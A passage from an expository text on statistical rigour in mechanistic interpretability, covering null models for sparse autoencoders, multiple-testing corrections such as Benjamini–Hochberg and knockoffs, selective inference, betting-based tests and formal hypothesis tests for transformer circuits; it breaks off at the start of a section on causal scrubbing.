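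One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same sparse z, so an autoencoder may find the same features as before. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in toy models, and some evidence that random networks make their inputs sparser. They left open which effect matters more.

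The features from random networks differed from those of trained networks in a way that the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers handle more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, and many features fired on only one or a few tokens. Such features can still score well, since a feature that fires on the word "span" gets a nearly perfect score for the description "the word 'span'".

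Several people made this point in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which discussed whether the finding discredited sparse autoencoders. One commenter noted that all three sample features from random networks in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Another commenter bet that features from random networks would prove much worse on inspection. The thread also cites a similar control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer transformer. When the transformer's weights were random, Anthropic's team found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the rest.

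These replies are right that the result doesn't show sparse autoencoders to be useless, and Heap and colleagues agree. They first circulated the paper as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, then changed the title to emphasise the problem with the metrics. But the replies don't show that the average description score is evidence of learning. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose *SAEBench* is a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, also observe that automated description scores often fail to distinguish between autoencoder designs. A researcher who used the average score as T in the Monte Carlo test would often find no difference between the networks, whereas the spread over tokens might separate them clearly.

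The subject matter also affects the result. Heap and colleagues cite earlier research on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a fork, may not be sparse in the way word meanings are.

Interpretable features can also come from the network when the data contain nothing to interpret. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of CLIP, an image model, in response to 1.3 million samples of noise. Many of the resulting features were highly interpretable and consistent, judging by the real photographs that activated them. Since the noise had no content, the features must reflect something in the trained CLIP model.

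### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the encoder, the part that decides which features are active. In a second, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they trained the dictionary directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

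On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen version nearly matched the fully trained autoencoder. Its average description score was 0.88, against 0.90, and it captured 79 per cent of the variation in the representations, against 85 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticising the evaluation, not the whole approach.

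The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because it leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a cosine close to zero. The strictly frozen versions are better nulls, and their reconstructions were clearly worse, capturing about 58 and 60 per cent of the variation. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had a description score above 0.7. Full training therefore adds something on these measures, though less than the raw scores suggest.

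The team also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the designs captured about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. At least in data like these, an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well even when most of its features are wrong.

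Each autoencoder for Gemma took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so 239 null versions would take nearly 2,900 hours. Most such comparisons now use only a few null models and yield no useful p-value. Checking whether features recur when training starts from a different seed takes less computing time and can supplement these comparisons. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high description scores for autoencoders on a random GPT-2, but their features did not recur across seeds.

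### Information that is present and information that is used

Comparing a probe's performance on trained and random networks doesn't show whether later layers use the property. For example, Pythia might use the geographic information in its embeddings to answer a question about which city is further north, even if no later layer made the coordinates easier to read.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for use by removing the information. If a property lies along one direction w of length 1, the researcher replaces each representation h with

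h′ = h − (w·h)w

and runs the remaining layers on h′. A change in the output suggests that the network was using something along that direction.

Removing any direction can change the model's output, so this experiment also needs a null. The researcher can remove random directions one at a time and apply the Monte Carlo formula to the changes in output. Suppose removing the sentiment direction changes the model's classification of 12 per cent of reviews, and 2 of 99 random directions have at least as large an effect. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03. But representations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and they typically vary little along a random direction. A fairer null would use directions along which the representations vary as much as they do along w.

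If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the property. The probe may have found only one of several directions that carry it, or other components may compensate for the loss.

A successful intervention can also mislead, as Korznikov and colleagues found with a test of causal editing. The test takes the features active on "Tokyo", transfers some of their values to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72, the soft-frozen one 0.73, and even one with a strictly frozen dictionary scored around 0.6. The test trains a mask to choose which of 73,728 features to transfer, and with so many directions available, a suitable combination may exist even when the individual directions are arbitrary. A successful edit therefore shows that the model uses information at that layer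 about which country Paris is in, but not that it uses the particular features in the autoencoder's dictionary.

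## Searching thousands of neurons and features without false discoveries

A sparse autoencoder for a small language model can have 20,000 features. Suppose a researcher looks for features that track sentiment by testing each one for a correlation with the labels on a set of film reviews. If none of the features is related to sentiment and her significance threshold is 0.05, about 1,000 of them (20,000 × 0.05) will still pass by chance. When she reads the texts that activate the strongest ones, some will probably seem to track sentiment.

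### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni threshold for m tests is 0.05/m, or 0.0000025 for 20,000 features. A feature with no real effect (a null feature) has at most a 0.05/m chance of passing. The chance that at least one null feature passes can't exceed the sum of these chances, so it is at most 0.05.

This is strict for an exploratory search. Someone who plans to follow up 200 candidates may not mind if ten of them turn out to be false. A more suitable target is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it in three steps:

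1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/m.
3. Find the largest k that meets this threshold and report the first k features, even if one of the earlier ones missed its own threshold.

Here is the procedure on ten p-values:

| k | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Reported by Benjamini–Hochberg | Reported by Bonferroni (threshold 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
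| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.015 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.050 | No | No |

Six features pass without a correction, five pass Benjamini–Hochberg and two pass Bonferroni. If all ten features were null, about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them would have p-values of 0.019 or less. Five do, so the estimated false share is 0.19/5, or about 4 per cent. Benjamini–Hochberg stops at five because including the sixth feature would raise the estimate to 0.4/6, or about 7 per cent.

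The 5 per cent target is an average over many repetitions of the search, so any one list may contain a larger share of false findings. Also, m must include everything the researcher might have reported. If she searched an autoencoder at each of 12 layers and kept the best layer, m is 240,000.

A Monte Carlo test of 20,000 features would need at least 399,999 null models for any feature to pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20,000. Benjamini–Hochberg can work with far fewer if there are many real effects. If 400 features beat every null model, the threshold for the 400th is 400 × 0.05/20,000 = 0.001, which 999 null models are enough to reach.

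Neither correction filters out effects that are real but too small to matter. On a million independent passages, a correlation of 0.005 is five standard errors from zero, so it passes a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 features. A researcher with that much data needs a minimum effect size as well as a p-value.

### When features are correlated

Features in a dictionary are often correlated, for instance when several respond to variants of one concept. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds, because adding up each test's chance of a false positive doesn't require independence, but the correction becomes stricter than necessary. If the 20,000 features were 200 groups of 100 identical copies, there would be only 200 distinct tests, and a threshold of 0.05/200 would be enough. That is a hundred times higher than Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/20,000.

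The standard proof for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. To cover every kind of correlation, statisticians divide the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.5 for 20,000 features. The smaller thresholds make real effects harder to detect. In the example with ten p-values, only one feature would survive, fewer than under Bonferroni.

Correlation also makes the results of a single search more variable. With groups of 100 identical copies, false positives occur 100 at a time. Most searches might report none and a few might report hundreds, even though the share of findings that are false, averaged across searches, stays below 5 per cent.

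### Choosing and measuring on the same data

If the researcher measures how strongly her best features track sentiment using the same data she used to find them, her estimates will be too high. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032. Among 20,000 independent null features, the strongest correlation will typically be around 0.13 in absolute value, if the estimates are roughly normal. On new reviews, the same feature's correlation would be zero on average.

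Bonferroni would exclude that feature, because a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to pass here. But the correction doesn't fix exaggerated estimates among the features that pass, and a stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. A feature with a true correlation of 0.10 passes only when chance raises its estimate to 0.15 or more, so she overstates the correlation by at least half whenever she reports it.

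The simplest remedy is to choose features on one part of the data and measure them on another. Estimates from the second part are free of this bias, however she chose the features. If she carries 20 features forward, she has to correct for 20 tests instead of 20,000. Each step then has less data, though, and she can't choose again after seeing the second set of results. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), for example, ranks features on one set of labelled data and re-evaluates them on an independent set.

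### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic decoys that make it possible to control false discoveries without setting data aside. For each feature, the researcher generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the label. She then fits a single model to the real and fake features together and computes, for each pair,

W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

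A null feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many null features have W at or above t. For a false discovery rate of q, she uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports the features with W ≥ t. At q = 0.1 the method reports either at least ten features or none, because the numerator is never below 1.

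Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. To keep the calculation manageable, Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation. Choosing features this way doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it could leave out rare features that matter. At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512.

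The paper concludes that about 25 per cent of these features carry information about sentiment and the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious. The claim about the 75 per cent doesn't follow, since a real effect can be too weak to detect. The method can also fail to select a feature that duplicates another, because it measures what each feature adds to the rest. The paper also suggests that researchers could report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which treats an average as an upper limit. It describes features with strongly negative W as misleading, although null features should produce some negative values by chance.

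A more basic concern is that Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, while the guarantee requires the correct joint distribution of the features. Sparse autoencoder features are exactly zero on many inputs, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. The paper doesn't report a run with shuffled labels, which would have been a useful check because the method should then select almost nothing. Enkhbayar also measured the 77.4 per cent classification accuracy on the training sentences, so it is likely to be too high.

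Enkhbayar calls this the first use of knockoffs in mechanistic interpretability, and the area still seems little explored. Half a year later, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) said in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by twelve statisticians, that their field could develop multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons. They think finding a circuit closely resembles selecting a few variables from a huge number of candidates. They also worry that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which leaves room for cherry-picking. They name low power and uncertainty about the distribution of the features as open problems for knockoffs, and both are relevant to Enkhbayar's analysis.

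### Conditioning on the selection

Selective inference takes another route. The researcher uses the same data for choosing and testing, but calculates the p-value only among datasets that would have led to the same choice. Suppose she tests a feature only if its estimated effect is more than 2 standard errors above zero, and one feature comes out at 2.5. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.006. But she would never have tested a feature below 2, so the right comparison is with null estimates above 2:

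P(Z > 2.5) / P(Z > 2) = 0.0062 / 0.0228 ≈ 0.27

where Z has a standard normal distribution. The apparently strong result is quite ordinary among features that got as far as a test.

The statistician Ichiro Takeuchi and his collaborators have applied this idea to maps that highlight the parts of an image a network focuses on. Their earlier methods covered convolutional networks, many of which are piecewise linear, a property that simplifies the calculation. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, extended the approach to vision transformers, which are not piecewise linear. They treat an image as a true picture plus normally distributed noise. The null hypothesis is that the true picture has the same average brightness inside and outside the highlighted region.

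To compute the p-value, they vary the image along a line that changes the difference in brightness between the two areas. They run the network at many points on this line and note the points where it highlights exactly the same region as before. They then compare the observed difference with a normal distribution restricted to those points. For a brain scan with a tumour, both the ordinary and the selective p-values were 0.000 to three decimal places. For a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was again 0.000 but the selective p-value was 0.801. In simulations, the ordinary test and a permutation test both gave too many false positives. A Bonferroni correction prevented this but had much less power than the selective test.

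However, the test compares pixel brightness, so a small p-value shows that the highlighted region differs from the rest of the image but doesn't establish that the network used the region for its diagnosis. To apply selective inference to an autoencoder, researchers would have to work out which datasets would have led to the same choice of feature, which may be difficult for a complicated search. Maleki and colleagues note that these methods often need strict assumptions, and that alternatives with weaker assumptions are often conservative.

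### Testing concepts by betting

A researcher can narrow the search by naming the concepts of interest beforehand, as Kim and colleagues did in 2018 with concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's representations of, say, striped images from those of random images, and took the direction it learned as the concept "stripes". For a class such as "zebra", they then measured the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raised the network's zebra score. They repeated the training with many different sets of random images and used a t-test to check whether the average share differed from 0.5. This guards against directions that reflect one unlucky random set, but it doesn't account for the choice of striped images, which stays the same in every run.

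Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether an image classifier's prediction depends on a concept once the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" may correlate with the prediction "dog" only because dogs in photographs often have sticks. If so, "stick" should add no information about the prediction once "tail" and "paws" are known. The null hypothesis is that the prediction Y and the concept's score Z are independent given the scores of all the other concepts.

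Their test is a series of bets against the null hypothesis:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Take a new image and record the prediction, the score Z and the other concepts' scores.
3. Draw a fake score from the distribution of Z given the other concepts' scores. If the null hypothesis is true, swapping the real score for the fake one makes no difference to the joint distribution.
4. Apply a function, fitted only to earlier images, that tends to give higher values to real combinations than to fake ones. The payoff κ is the difference between its values for the real and fake combinations, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1.
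5. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction staked, fixed before seeing the image.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If v is 0.5 and κ is 0.4 every time, the wealth grows by 20 per cent per image and passes 20 at the 17th. Under the null hypothesis the average payoff is zero, so the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The researcher can therefore check after every image and stop whenever she likes. Doing that with ordinary p-values would inflate the false positive rate. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) argues that such betting scores are easier to interpret than p-values and power.

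When testing several concepts, Teneggi and Sulam raise the required wealth. With 20 concepts and a false discovery rate of 0.05, the first has to reach 20/0.05 = 400, the second 200, the third about 133, and so on. Their guarantee holds under any correlation between the tests, unlike the standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee.

Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly each test rejects, though they say guarantees about these times remain an open question. The ranking can also depend on the analyst's choices, such as the kernel used to compare distributions. In one experiment on artificial data, a test with a simple linear kernel never detected the dependence, however strong they made it. The method also needs a good model of each concept's score given the others. Building such models is feasible for the roughly 20 concepts they have in mind but would be much harder for 20,000 autoencoder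 features.

### From a correlated feature to an effective one

A feature's association can survive every correction even when the feature has little influence on the output. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often this happens in autoencoders trained on two Pythia models. The paper uses separate data to train the autoencoders, interpret the features and test the interpretations. It first pairs each feature with the next token that is most over-represented when the feature is active, and accepts the pairing if the token is more than four times as common as usual. All 16 artificial null features failed this test.

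The paper then ablates highly enriched features and checks whether the model gets worse specifically at predicting the paired token. It did for 45 per cent of 405 features, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features matched for activity. An effect counted if it was more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. About ten of 405 null features would pass that test by chance, so multiple testing can't explain the result. The share that passed ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across the four layers tested. Some features may have failed because their effects were real but too small to measure on the available text.

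Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason for the gap. Suppose two activations are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does nothing. More text won't help, because the two activations never differ until someone intervenes. To estimate the effect of an intervention, Guo and colleagues use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output F changes as each activation changes. If an intervention changes the activations by Δ, its approximate average effect is

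α = 𝔼[Δ · ∇F]

Guo and colleagues selected features with Benjamini–Hochberg on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. The procedure selected 39 features for the task that includes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". On this prompt, ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, but those results agree with it. Across four models, the effect estimated from gradients was typically only 3 to 5 per cent as large as the slope of a linear probe on the same feature.

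When an ablation had an effect, gradients also predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probes. The probes scored below half partly because they read only the last token, where many features never fired. They predicted no effect for those features, which counted as wrong. Gradients describe the effects of small changes, and when Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient estimate was badly off for most of them. Features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen with Benjamini–Hochberg in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-2B.

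Interventions can also become a search when a researcher monitors results as they arrive and concentrates on the cases that look most likely to fail. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses betting to construct confidence intervals that remain valid under this monitoring and adaptive sampling. Compared with a simpler construction, this reduced the resources needed to certify a result by a factor of 10 to 30.

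## Testing a proposed circuit

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", a task called indirect-object identification. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads, the units that run in parallel within each attention layer. They measured how well the circuit reproduces the network's answers, but they had no reference point for judging whether the match was good.

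Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, provided reference points in the form of five hypothesis tests. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two of these are hard-coded: a compiler called Tracr translated a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the true circuit is known. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". Researchers found the other four circuits in trained networks:

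- indirect-object identification, in GPT-2 small
- greater-than, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- induction, in a two-layer transformer, which continues a repeated sequence, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"
- docstring, in a four-layer transformer, which predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function

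### Faithfulness as a number

Shi and colleagues treat the network M as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each edge carries one node's output to another node's input. A circuit C consists of some of the edges, and the rest form its complement, C̄.

To run the circuit, a researcher needs values to feed along the missing edges. For most of the tasks, Shi and colleagues take these values from a run on a corrupted prompt, a copy of the original with the key words changed. For example, they change 1973 to 1901, so the answer no longer has to be above 73.

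A score s measures how well an output answers the prompt. For indirect-object identification, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the number the network gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. A common definition of faithfulness is then

F(M, C) = 𝔼[ (s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y))² ]

where the average is over the task's prompts x and their correct answers y. Despite the name, a lower value means a more faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 0.2 on their own measure, which is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score.

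### Equivalence with the full network

If the circuit is as good as the network, each should beat the other about half the time. Let θ be the probability that the circuit gets a higher score than the network on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is

|θ − ½| < ε

with ε = 0.1, so θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The test statistic is the distance between ½ and the observed share of wins. A rejection means that the circuit and the network are not equivalent on the task. All four circuits from trained networks failed. The indirect-object circuit beat GPT-2 on 24 per cent of prompts, and the others won on 10 per cent or fewer.

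Those failures are solid evidence, but a pass would mean much less. A circuit passes when the test does not reject, so a small sample makes passing easier. With 20 prompts, the test rejects only if the circuit does better than the network on at least 17 prompts or at most 3. (Sixteen gives a p-value of about 0.051.) If the network really does better on 70 per cent of prompts, which is well outside the tolerance, the circuit still passes about 89 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this kind of error.

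The remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis:

|θ − ½| ≥ ε

The circuit now passes only if the data rule out both θ ≤ 0.4 and θ ≥ 0.6, each in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Drug regulators use the same approach to compare a generic drug with the original. With 20 prompts no circuit could pass. Even a 10–10 split would not rule out θ ≤ 0.4, because a circuit with θ = 0.4 would win 10 or more times in about 24 per cent of samples. Passing becomes possible with roughly 75 to 80 prompts. A circuit whose true θ is exactly ½ needs about 210 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

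Counting wins has two other drawbacks. A circuit that is far overconfident on half the prompts and far underconfident on the rest would pass. A perfect copy of the network would fail because it always ties and never wins, so Shi and colleagues could not run the test on the Tracr circuits, which they count as passing by design. A reversed test on F itself, with the null hypothesis that F exceeds some tolerance, would solve both problems, but the researcher would have to justify a tolerance in the units of the score.

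### What remains after removing the circuit

If the circuit does all the work, the complement's performance should be unrelated to the network's. The null hypothesis of the independence test is that s(C̄(x), y) and s(M(x), y) are statistically independent. An ordinary correlation could miss a curved relationship, so Shi and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which works as follows:

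1. For every pair of prompts i and j, compute a similarity Kᵢⱼ between the complement's two scores, which is high if they are close and near 0 if they are far apart.
2. Do the same with the network's scores to get Lᵢⱼ.
3. Shift both tables so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply the tables entry by entry and average the products.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when prompts that look alike by one set of scores also look alike by the other. To find out how large it would be by chance, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the network's scores among the prompts, which breaks any link between the two sets, and recomputes the HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real pairing.

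The induction circuit passed, with a p-value of 0.669. The p-values for indirect-object identification and docstring were 0.01, and for greater-than the reported value was 0.000. (The procedure omits the 1s in the Monte Carlo formula for random networks, so it can return a p-value of zero.)

Shi and colleagues interpret a rejection as showing that information relevant to the task survives the removal of the circuit, but a shared bias could also explain it. If "Mary" is a more common name than "John", the complement and the network may both favour "Mary" regardless of the sentence. Their scores would then rise and fall together even if the complement contained no information about who received the apple. The induction circuit's pass also calls for caution, since the dataset has only 40 sequences and the test may have had little power.

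### Unnecessary edges

A circuit is minimal if it has no edges to spare. The effect of removing an edge e is

δ(e, C) = 𝔼| s(C(x), y) − s(C₋ₑ(x), y) |

where C₋ₑ is the circuit without e. This is rarely exactly zero, so the researcher needs to know how large an effect a useless edge would have. Shi and colleagues add a random path from input to output to the circuit, assume that the path is useless, and remove one of its new edges. They repeat this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others.

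The null hypothesis is that removing edge e has a larger effect than removing a random added edge more than 90 per cent of the time. The statistic is the share of added edges with a smaller effect than e. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, e is unnecessary by this standard. The circuit fails if any edge is found unnecessary after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. The correction makes rejections rarer, so the circuit is more likely to pass.

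The results of the three idealised tests were:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The caption of the paper's version of this table equates a tick with a rejected null hypothesis, but the text makes clear that a tick means a pass. The paper also contradicts itself about the docstring circuit, which the main text counts as minimal even though an appendix says that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones.

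Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about 50 per cent of the edges in the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, and about 20 per cent of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect. Researchers use both circuits as references for scoring algorithms that search for circuits automatically, so an algorithm that correctly left out the unnecessary half of the greater-than circuit would get a lower score for doing so.

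### Comparison with random circuits

The remaining two tests are less strict, and in both, rejecting the null hypothesis counts in the proposed circuit's favour. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit in less than 90 per cent of comparisons. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. They draw 100 of these and count how many are less faithful than the proposed circuit.

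If the true share were exactly 90 per cent, the candidate would win at least 95 comparisons with probability 0.058 and at least 96 with probability 0.024. Rejecting the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level therefore requires at least 96 wins.

With 100 random circuits, the Monte Carlo formula gives the same threshold, because p = 5/101 ≈ 0.0495 if four of them do as well as the candidate. With 1,000 random circuits, the two tests differ. A candidate that beats 920 of them passes the sufficiency test, but its Monte Carlo p-value is 81/1,001 ≈ 0.08. The sufficiency test supports only the claim that the circuit beats at least 90 per cent of random circuits.

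Random circuits of the same size usually perform poorly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them with circuits for telling living from non-living things in four models. The random circuits restored no meaningful performance, and their faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points lower than that of the discovered circuits. But *Query Circuits* (2025) found that random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so a discovered circuit that scores 0.2 there may have captured nothing.

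Shi and colleagues make the test harder by enlarging the random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits still outperformed random circuits 90 per cent as large as the whole network, and the other two outperformed random circuits 30 per cent as large. The 90 per cent result is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large can lack an edge that the task depends on. If each edge had a 0.9 chance of being included, a random circuit would contain all the edges of a 50-edge candidate only about once in 200 draws (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

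The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the candidate circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit. The null hypothesis is that removing the candidate does more damage at most 90 per cent of the time, and the statistic is again the number of comparisons in which it does more damage. All four candidates passed when the random circuits were drawn from the part of the network outside the candidate, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole network.

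Strangely, removing either of the two GPT-2 candidate circuits by substituting activations from corrupted prompts did more damage than removing the entire network this way. One possible reason is that removing everything gives the network's answer to the corrupted prompt, which may be fairly neutral between "Mary" and "John", while removing only the circuit could leave components that push towards the wrong name. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

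*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) presents their suite as the statistical formalisation of circuit evaluation. Some later papers compare circuits with random ones but omit the formal test. *MechRL* (2026), for example, checks that a discovered circuit contains the components in the published one, that the behaviour collapses without the discovered circuit, and that a random circuit of the same size is unfaithful.

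Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare circuits with random sets of components matched by type as well as number. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4 per cent of the components but as much as 41 per cent of a circuit. A random set matched only by number would consist almost entirely of attention heads, so the test would partly compare heads with MLPs. Even compared with sets matched by type, the circuits were clearly necessary for five of the six tasks tested.

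They then used the circuits for the other five tasks as the reference. With one discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many of the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for almost anything. A circuit can therefore easily outperform random circuits and still reveal little about its task. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, although different neurons tended to appear for different prompts.

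None of these comparisons shows that a circuit is unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits that barely overlap but are equally acceptable by the usual criteria.

### The choice of ablation

Every test so far depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing activations. Wang and colleagues reported that the indirect-object circuit recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes in method. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes, and in one version the median score was well above 100 per cent. The score fell when they used activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies.

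The percentage of the network's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent.

Miller and colleagues use the Tracr proportion program to show that the true circuit can also depend on the ablation. One edge in this network carries token positions. Positions are the same in a corrupted prompt, so replacing the edge's activations with those from that prompt preserves the information, and the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros destroys the information, so the edge becomes essential. Neither answer is wrong, because a researcher who wants to explain how the network represents token positions should include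 the edge, while one who takes that information as given can leave it out.

The choice of replacement values can decide whether a circuit works at all. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes keeping 67 attention heads and replacing the output of the others at the final step of the task. In the intact model, the right answer had a margin of 1.13 nats (a unit of log-probability). When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the margin fell to about −0.8 or −0.9, so the model gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

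Some newer tools avoid relying on a single setting. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for several ablation methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for discovery methods, averages over circuit sizes. It also scores whether the circuit helps performance separately from whether it matches the network, since a single score can mix the two. A circuit that recovers 120 per cent of the logit difference scores well on performance but worse on matching the network.

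Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores at least rank circuits correctly. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also matched the network's answers more often on new prompts. They always measured these matches using activations from other prompts.

For edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs when it too used activations from other prompts. When it used zeros, the figure was 53.4 per cent, no better than chance, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher matched the network about 26 percentage points less often than the better ones. Among circuits from four automatic discovery methods, the error rate with activations from other prompts was 13 to 24 per cent, depending on the method.

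Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong preferences to altered signals that reach the circuit from outside. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, 96 of the preferences reversed. But their standard of comparison is itself an ablation, so the results from replacing activations with zeros partly reflect the difference between two ablations. The lower error rates with activations from other prompts are a fairer measure of the score. Some of those errors are probably noise, since among the edited versions of the four published circuits, the preferred one was on average only 1 to 4 points worse.

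### Causal scrubbing

Shi and colleagues test which edges matter, but a circuit claim usually also covers what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an earlier method that tests both. A hypothesis consists of a simple program and a map from its steps to parts of the network.

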